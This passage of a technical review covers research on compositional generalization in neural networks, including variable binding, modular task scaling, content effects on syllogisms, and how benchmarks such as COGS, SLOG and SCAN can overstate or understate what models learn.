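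| What varied | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Words in the vocabulary | 100 | 5% | 500 | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that appear in only one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The row for rules mixes two changes, because the ten rules also use patterns of five items instead of three.

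Ordinary accuracy would not have shown most of these differences. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words, and those whose words each had a fixed role, still solved new prompts of the familiar kind. Because a network trained with fixed roles can recognise the rule from the last word of the example alone, Li and Webb swapped the roles at test time. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed this test when every word had had a fixed role, but networks with larger vocabularies succeeded at every level of bias. Long training also helped networks with small vocabularies, whose flip rate rose sharply some time after they had solved the task with a statistical shortcut.

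They then removed features of the transformer that might favour abstract roles. The flip rate stayed at 100% when each position had its own feed-forward weights, and also when queries, keys and values came from one shared matrix. It was about 90% when a small network replaced the dot product in attention. A plain feed-forward network without attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 training steps to reach top accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not architecture, is the main cause.

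That conclusion needs two qualifications. Li and Webb's feed-forward network used the same table of word vectors for every position, so a repeated word entered as the same vector each time, apart from a position signal. The networks of Weyde and Kopparti, which failed on identity rules, had a separate input unit for each letter in each position and so lacked this link. Li and Webb also trained their network on 5 million prompts, while ESBN learned identity rules from 8,640 problems made from five characters. The tasks are not identical, but built-in separation still appears valuable when data are scarce.

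The networks also developed only one of the three kinds of head that Yang and colleagues had found, symbol abstraction heads. To apply the rule, they stored the two query words in separate parts of the final vector and, depending on the rule, rotated that vector so that the right word reached the output.

On a second task, networks read prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall". A similar intervention swapped the labels that tie a person to a description. It succeeded 23% of the time with a five-word vocabulary and almost always with larger vocabularies.

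### Composing variable binding with addition

Identity rules require a single operation. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied how a two-layer transformer combines two operations. Its input assigns numbers to letters and ends with a sum to compute, as in "c = 20, a = 45, c + a". The answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 59, here 6. The sum can contain two numbers, two letters or one of each.

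They withheld about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers in every form. If 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. They also kept some letters out of the left side of the sum and others out of the right side. The network scored 99.4% on the withheld pairs and 99.6% on letters on the side they had been kept out of.

The network solves "c + a" as follows:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the letter just before it, so 20 gains a label for c and 45 a label for a. The final equals sign attends to the two letters in the sum and collects their labels.
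2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers whose labels match, and so retrieves 20 and 45.
3. A feed-forward layer adds them.

Sums written directly in numbers use the same feed-forward layer. Exoo and colleagues isolated the parts of the network that do the addition, which gave the correct answer for 99.94% of all pairs of numbers tested. The addition circuit therefore adds numbers regardless of their source, much like a module in a neural module network.

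The network learned this in three phases. It mastered direct sums in the first 5,000 training steps, and its accuracy on sums with letters then rose sharply. But until about step 14,500 it still failed on sums with the letter b on the right, where b had never appeared in training, because the equals sign did not attend to b strongly enough. By step 16,000 it had corrected this. The network learned the task only if training included at least a quarter of the possible number pairs, and at least one sum with two letters for every five sums without any.

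Ootani's small transformers failed on a seemingly similar problem, in which they had seen the right-hand object and the shape property but not the two together. One likely reason for the difference is that Ootani's training data covered less, with only three kinds of question. In Exoo and colleagues' task, most of the 12 letters appeared on both sides of the sum, which is evidence that the sides are interchangeable.

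### Scaling the number of tasks and the size of the network

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether an ordinary feed-forward network can learn tasks made of hidden modules. Their tasks resemble those of Schug and colleagues. A teacher has M modules, each of which is a matrix of weights Θ. A task combines up to K of them:

f(x) = Ω ReLU((Σₖ zₖ Θₖ) x)

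Here zₖ is the strength of module k, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the output matrix Ω is the same for all tasks. Choosing three of 16 modules per task gives 560 possible selections, and choosing six of 32 gives 906,192. The student network receives x and a description of the task, and has no modules of its own.

The network's accuracy on withheld tasks rose as Redhardt and colleagues added training tasks and, given enough of them, as they enlarged the network. The number of training tasks it needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Once the network was large enough, the form of the task description mattered little. A list of the modules, an instruction in words and a set of solved examples each led to an R² of at least 0.97 on new combinations.

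A larger network can memorise more, so it is not obvious why size should help. Redhardt and colleagues proved that the number of neurons a network needs to handle every combination of modules grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every task requires exponentially more neurons, so the general solution becomes much smaller than the memorised one as the number of tasks grows. They did not prove that training will find the general solution.

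Success also depends on the training tasks, which must include every module and link all the modules together, as in the work of Schug and colleagues. Redhardt and colleagues proved that the links are necessary for every kind of learner, not only for students with the same structure as the teacher. Making a few modules especially common did not reduce accuracy, but making a few especially rare did, perhaps because a network can easily memorise the few tasks that contain them.

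A linear classifier could identify a task's modules from the activity of the inner layers in networks that generalised. In networks that failed to generalise, this information faded in the deeper layers, even when the input listed the modules. Redhardt and colleagues found a similar relation in four image generators, using prompts that combine unusual elements, such as an animal with fruit for eyes. The better a classifier could identify the elements from the generator's activity, the more often the picture was correct (R² of 0.49 to 0.76).

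### More examples or more combinations

Adding data does not help networks handle new combinations if the new examples repeat old ones. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained vision networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and withheld some of the pairs. More images of the same training pairs did not improve accuracy on the withheld pairs, even though the researchers chose each network's best training checkpoint by its test accuracy, which favours the networks. Accuracy did improve when the training data included more colours and shapes, and more pairings of them.

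With enough variety, the networks came to represent an object as a sum of one vector for each property. Uselis and colleagues proved that when this holds, two observed pairings per property value are enough to identify all the others. Simple arithmetic shows why so few suffice:

red square − red circle + blue circle = blue square

The red and circle parts cancel, and blue and square remain. But large image collections contain few of the possible pairings. Uselis and colleagues found that LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of plausible combinations such as "tiny seat" or "melted apple". Large pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINO, scored above chance on withheld pairs but far from perfectly.

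A larger network does not make up for missing variety either. Chang and colleagues found that the amount of data needed grew at much the same rate whatever the network's size.

A pretrained language model can also need examples of the combination itself. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen3-8B on problems that apply two operations in sequence. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved none of them without worked two-step examples in its later training. It solved 18.3% with 100 examples and 33.6% with 250.

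The model solved problems from 139 of the 427 pairs of operations in the test, so it did not just memorise the pairs in the examples. But the gains depended heavily on which operation came last. The model solved 69% of the problems that ended with "canvas" and none that ended with "crop" or "subgrid". Qwen3-8B is small by the standards of 2026, so these scores are better evidence about the value of worked examples than about the limits of the strongest models.

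### Believable arguments

A system that has fully separated rules from content would judge an argument by its form alone. Take two arguments:

- All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins can fly.
- All cats are mammals. Some mammals are pets. So some cats are pets.

The first argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, but the conclusion is false. The second has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the mammals that are pets might all be dogs. People tend to accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones whatever the form of the argument, which psychologists call a content effect.

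In 2022, Dasgupta and colleagues showed that large language models have similar content effects on syllogisms and other reasoning tasks. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reviews later findings. A 2024 study found systematic errors in even the largest models of Google's PaLM 2 family, including sensitivity to the order of the variables, which is an effect of arrangement rather than content. Other work traced the circuit that language models use for syllogisms and found that attention heads that encode beliefs about the world can interfere with it. This fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion that content effects may arise because the role vectors still contain traces of particular words.

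SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, made the problem one of its tasks in 2026. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the measure. The organisers sort syllogisms into four groups, according to whether they are valid and whether they are plausible. They compare accuracy on valid and invalid arguments, and on plausible and implausible ones, balancing each comparison over the other property. The content effect is the average of the two gaps. The final score combines it with accuracy:

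score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

If the content effect is measured in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy and no content effect scores 95. A content effect of one point reduces the score to 56, and an effect of five points reduces it to 34. The score can therefore rank a less accurate system with no content effect above a more accurate one with a small effect. In other parts of the competition, systems must separate relevant premises from irrelevant ones, and do both tasks in several languages.

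One proposed remedy, activation steering, adds a vector to a model's internal activity while it reasons, to reduce the influence of believability. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) instead describes training on syllogisms that a program generates from logical schemes, so the form of an argument does not depend on what a language model tends to write. The training objective gives extra weight to the groups of examples that the system handles worst. It also includes a term that encourages the system to give the same answer when only the wording changes.

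Translating an argument into symbols removes the content before the rule applies. "All birds can fly" becomes "All A are B", and a program can then check the form exactly. Two-stream networks make a similar separation, but inside the network. If a paraphrase or an error in extracting the premises produces the wrong formula, the program checks the wrong argument. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* therefore combines a language model with formal verification, so that a failed translation does not decide the answer. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) examines how the choice of logical notation affects a language model's performance.

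## What high scores on held-out combinations show

Researchers mostly judge these designs and training methods by accuracy on held-out combinations, the first of Willkomm and colleagues' three levels of evidence. High accuracy is good evidence that a network has learned a rule only if a network without the rule would have failed. Some held-out combinations differ only superficially from ones in the training data, so a network can get them right without the rule. Other tests require an unfamiliar output format, which can make a network fail even if it has learned the rule.

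### Different steps, same result

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a network receives a string of letters and a list of functions to apply in order. Three of the functions are filter, which keeps only the vowels; mode, which returns the most frequent letter; and sort, which puts the letters in alphabetical order. The table shows the result after each step for two orderings of these functions.

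| Input | filter, mode, sort | mode, sort, filter |
|---|---|---|
| banana | aaa, a, a | a, a, a |
| pepper | ee, e, e | p, p, nothing |

The two orders agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel. Suppose training includes the first order and the test includes the second. A network that has learned "give the most frequent vowel" as a single operation will answer the test correctly on strings like "banana" without combining the three steps in a new way. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence, and measure how much of a test it affects:

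δ = (test compositions equivalent to at least one training composition) / (all test compositions)

If 3 of 10 test compositions have an equivalent in training, δ is 0.3. Every pair of compositions was run on 1,000 random strings, and two compositions were linked if their outputs matched on at least 1% of the strings. Compositions joined by a chain of links count as one equivalence class.

### Networks that learn only the final answer

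Pruthi and colleagues used two sets of six functions. One consists of string operations: filter, mode, sort, concatenate, union and a shift of each letter to the next in the alphabet. The other consists of random letter substitutions, and no two compositions of these gave the same results. Each composition applied two to six different functions. They trained small transformers on a random 80% of the compositions of a given length and tested them on the rest. They trained some networks only on final answers and others also on the result of every step.

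On the letter substitutions, the answer-only networks scored 0% on unseen compositions of every length, although they were 90–100% accurate on new strings when they had practised the composition. The step-by-step networks were nearly perfect on the unseen compositions.

The answer-only networks also became nearly perfect when Pruthi and colleagues padded each composition with functions that do nothing. One such function can go in any of seven places among six real steps without changing the result, so after a random split, almost every test composition has several equivalents in the training set. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that such padding explains the partial success of answer-only networks in an earlier study, which also seems to have included training compositions in its average.

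On the string operations, they controlled δ directly. Accuracy was 0.4% when the test shared no equivalences with training, 10% when δ was 0.5 and 78% when δ was 1. Accuracy rose more slowly than δ at first, probably because a network needs several members of a class in training. On the padded letter substitutions, the network needed four or five of the seven members. Gemma 3-1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, showed a similar rise after fine-tuning.

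The result depends on which compositions count as equivalent. The table gives the accuracy of answer-only networks when Pruthi and colleagues required two compositions to agree on more of the strings before linking them.

| Agreement required | Nothing shared (δ = 0) | Everything shared (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of strings | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
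| 95% | 84% | 91% |

At the 95% threshold, a composition counted as new can give the same outputs as a training composition on nine strings out of ten. A benchmark that removes only exact duplicates would therefore still overstate what such networks can do.

The strict threshold may make the test too hard in another way. One class contains all 24 six-step string compositions that end with union followed by concatenate. Moving this class into the test set removes that ending from training, so poor coverage could explain some of the failure. The letter substitutions avoid this problem because they were split at random, and accuracy on them was still 0%.

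### Measuring a shift in coverage

Chang and colleagues' coverage principle concerns new inputs to one fixed task. Pruthi and colleagues measure a simpler property, how differently the functions are distributed in training and test. Their two measures both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is an item's share of the test and q its share of training. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical, grows when items that are common in the test are rare in training, and is infinite if a test item never occurs in training.

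- The position-wise shift, D_pos, compares which functions occur at step 1, step 2 and so on, and averages the divergences over the steps.
- The pair-wise shift, D_pair, compares which functions directly follow one another.

With three functions, A, B and C, training might contain the orders ACB, BAC, CAB and CBA, and the test ABC and BCA. At the first step, A and B each make up a quarter of training and half of the test, so the divergence is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.69. The other two steps give the same value, so D_pos is 0.69. Every function occurs at every step in training, but B followed by C never occurs there and makes up half of the pairs in the test, so D_pair is infinite.

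Both kinds of network became steadily less accurate as D_pos rose. On the letter substitutions, the pair-wise shift mattered only when some pairs were missing from training altogether. Skewing the training data also reduced the number of different compositions in it, from 360 to as few as 50. When Pruthi and colleagues allowed for this, the effect on the string operations was smaller but still significant.

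Poor coverage may also explain some failures to generalise to new lengths. Step-by-step networks trained on one number of functions did well only on similar numbers, and both shifts grew as the test length moved further from the training length.

### Right answers by the wrong route

A network that writes out the steps doesn't necessarily use them. On the string operations, the step-by-step networks often gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results. On the letter substitutions, which have no equivalences to exploit, accuracy was the same whether Pruthi and colleagues scored the final answer or every step.

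*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. A driving system has to stop for both red lights and pedestrians, so it can learn to treat pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. The mistake appears only when someone reuses the system in an emergency vehicle, which may pass red lights but must stop for people. A test of new combinations can reveal such a shortcut only if it includes cases where the shortcut and the rule give different answers.

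### Equivalent programs

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3-8B, which had to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Each problem has several solutions that compute the same function in different ways. The researchers chose nine functions with six programs each, and added four of each function's six programs to the fine-tuning data for none, five or all nine functions.

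Accuracy on the remaining programs rose substantially when fine-tuning had included other programs for the same function, and only slightly when it had not, though a few functions, such as minLength, improved anyway. Replacing the function names with random strings made no difference, so the model was not simply matching names to outputs. The experiment covers only nine functions, and the programs also differed in length and structure, so Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause.

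One proposal is to count a test composition as unseen only if it computes a function that no training composition computes. This definition suits tasks in which one composition is applied to many inputs. In SCAN, each command has a single correct output, so the main question is whether the arrangement of words in the command is new.

### How COGS's output format affected its scores

Many researchers concluded from COGS that structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models, which is also the title of a 2022 paper (*Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*). *ReCOGS* tested how much of the difficulty came from how Kim and Linzen wrote their logical forms. Its experiments changed the format or added training examples without altering the meanings, and averaged results over 20 runs.

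COGS writes the variable for the fourth word as three separate symbols, "x", "_" and "3". The first two carry no information, and removing them raised a transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on names that it had seen only in isolation and now had to use as objects. When they are included, "x" follows a comma about ten times as often as the most common name does, which pushes the network towards predicting "x" where a name belongs.

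The numbers also cause a problem because each one gives a word's position in the sentence, and more deeply nested sentences need numbers that never occurred in training. *ReCOGS* joined existing training sentences into longer ones, which supplied the missing numbers without adding deeper nesting. Accuracy on deeper nesting then rose far above the best published results of the time.

Moving some objects to the front of their sentences and inserting "um" raised the transformer's accuracy on subjects like "the cake on the plate" from 0% to 20.5%. Accuracy reached 83% when the training data included phrases like "a leaf painting the spaceship", where "painting" was written with the same symbol as prepositions. But *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* points out that this makes "painting" one more preposition, which turns the structural test into a lexical one.

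Changing a test's format can also make it too easy. Networks scored much higher on a 2022 version of COGS without variables, but that version represents "A zebra needs to walk" as a zebra needing a zebra to walk, without indicating that the two are the same animal. The networks no longer had to track which mentions refer to the same thing.

The revised benchmark replaces the position numbers with random ones. It counts an answer as correct if a consistent renaming of the variables turns it into the target, whatever the order of the clauses. Networks scored lower on it overall than on COGS, but no longer scored zero on any case. Accuracy rose when *ReCOGS* restored the position numbers, so the original numbering had also helped the networks. On the subject phrases, the LSTM now did better than the transformer (13.4% against 4.5%).

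### SLOG

COGS has only three structural cases. The *SLOG* benchmark (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) has 17, each with 1,000 test sentences. The table shows some of the SLOG paper's results, averaged over five runs, as reproduced in Wei (2026), *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*. AM-Parser uses a neural network to label each word and hand-written rules to combine the labels. T5 and the original LLaMA are pretrained language models.

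| Test case | AM-Parser | T5 | LLaMA | Transformer, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases nested 3 deep | 100.0% | 93.1% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| The same, nested 5–12 deep | 100.0% | 16.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Prepositional phrase in the subject | 57.6% | 0.8% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| "What did Emma give to the cat?" | 29.4% | 98.5% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?" | 41.4% | 0.4% | 73.5% | 42.4% |
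| All 17 cases | 70.8% | 40.6% | 40.1% | 27.1% |

T5 and LLaMA have almost the same average, but their results on the two kinds of question are nearly opposite. AM-Parser's scores on the second kind have a standard deviation of 42 points between runs, which its average does not show.

These scores ignore the order of the clauses and the names of the variables. When the output string has to match exactly, T5's score falls from 98.5% to 47.2%. Ignoring these differences in scoring does not remove every effect of format, because the order of the training outputs changes what the network has to do at each step. After *Type Diversity* reordered the clauses so that "jacket" came before the roles in the returning event, the share of answers to the second kind of question that wrongly contained more than one question mark fell from 63.2% to 18.1%.

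An average score for a single case can also mislead. Wei's own network, which labels each word with one of 24 grammatical types, scored 41.4% on questions that contain modified nouns. When Wei divided the 1,000 sentences into ten patterns, the network was right on every sentence in six of them and wrong on every sentence in the other four. The 41.4% is therefore the share of sentences that fit those six patterns, and doesn't indicate partial mastery.

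Wei attributes the failures to SLOG's training data containing no questions, and *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) also says it contains none. This appears to be a mistake. Both report 32,755 training sentences, compared with 24,155 in COGS, and *Type Diversity* gives "Who ate the cake?" and "What did Emma eat?" as examples of questions in the training set. The all-or-nothing pattern remains, but it needs another explanation.

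### Whether the training data settle the answer

Some researchers think a few of these tests are unfair. *ReCOGS* notes that languages often treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner that has seen "the cake on the plate" only as an object could reasonably conclude that such phrases occur only as objects. In 2019, Geiger and colleagues proposed that a fair training set should show each function with every kind of argument it takes in the test. By that standard, all three structural cases in COGS are unfair.

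*Type Diversity* replies that the standard is too strict, because people easily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never encountered. But people have years of experience with varied language, while a network trained only on COGS has been trained on just three kinds of noun phrase. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence about the architecture unless the training data give some reason to prefer the intended rule.

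### Whether benchmarks agree

If the benchmarks measure the same ability, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the others. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) ranked six models on 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, another set of questions paired with database queries. The models were two LSTMs and a transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained models T5 and BART, and a parser-based network designed for composition.

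Kendall's τ measures how similarly two tests rank the models. It is the share of model pairs that the tests put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The average τ between splits was 0.22. Six models form 15 pairs, so two tests agreed on about nine pairs on average, where chance would give seven or eight. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7. Rerunning the same split with new random seeds gave a τ of only 0.76.

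Sun and colleagues looked for patterns in the disagreement:

- **Kind of test.** Splits of the same dataset that withheld different things agreed slightly more (0.38) than splits of different datasets that withheld the same thing (0.32). The length splits of the four datasets agreed at only 0.16, so "generalises to longer sequences" was not a stable property of a model.
- **Source of the data.** Splits of human-written datasets agreed at 0.54, artificial ones at 0.22, and mixed pairs at 0.19.
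- **Familiar words.** When Sun and colleagues replaced words with invented strings, the accuracy of the pretrained models dropped sharply, while that of the networks trained from scratch did not. The pretrained models had probably met the "withheld" words in their pretraining text.

Each value of τ is a rough estimate because it comes from only six models, and those models are old. Results for specialised methods show the same pattern, though. The sparse tree machine of Soulos and colleagues beat a transformer on SCAN's one-example test but lost to it on GeoQuery, and the two-stream model that nearly solved "jump" did worse than ordinary networks on CFQ. Beating other models on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method will beat them on another, especially if the first benchmark is artificial and the second is not.

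### Reading a claimed gain

A reader can check a reported improvement with five questions:

1. **What did the training data leave out?** A gain on familiar words in new places says little about new structures or greater length. With a pretrained model, check whether the pretraining text could have contained the missing item, or look for a version of the test with invented words.
2. **Is the end-to-end function new?** List the training combinations that give the same result as a test combination on many inputs, not only on all of them. If the researchers have not separated these, a random split will probably put equivalents on both sides.
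3. **How strong is the baseline?** As the work of Csordás and colleagues on COGS suggests, a gain over a poorly trained transformer might disappear against a well-trained one.
4. **How many runs are there, and how far apart are they?** Five runs are too few when the standard deviation is 30 or 40 points. Check whether the figure is an average, a median or the best run, and whether the researchers chose settings by looking at the test scores.
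5. **What did the designer supply?** Lists of interchangeable words, a module layout, a parser and grammatical labels all carry part of the answer. Wei's network has no hand-written rules for combining words, but its training targets come from a parser that does. A fair comparison gives the baseline the same information, or counts that information as part of the method's cost.
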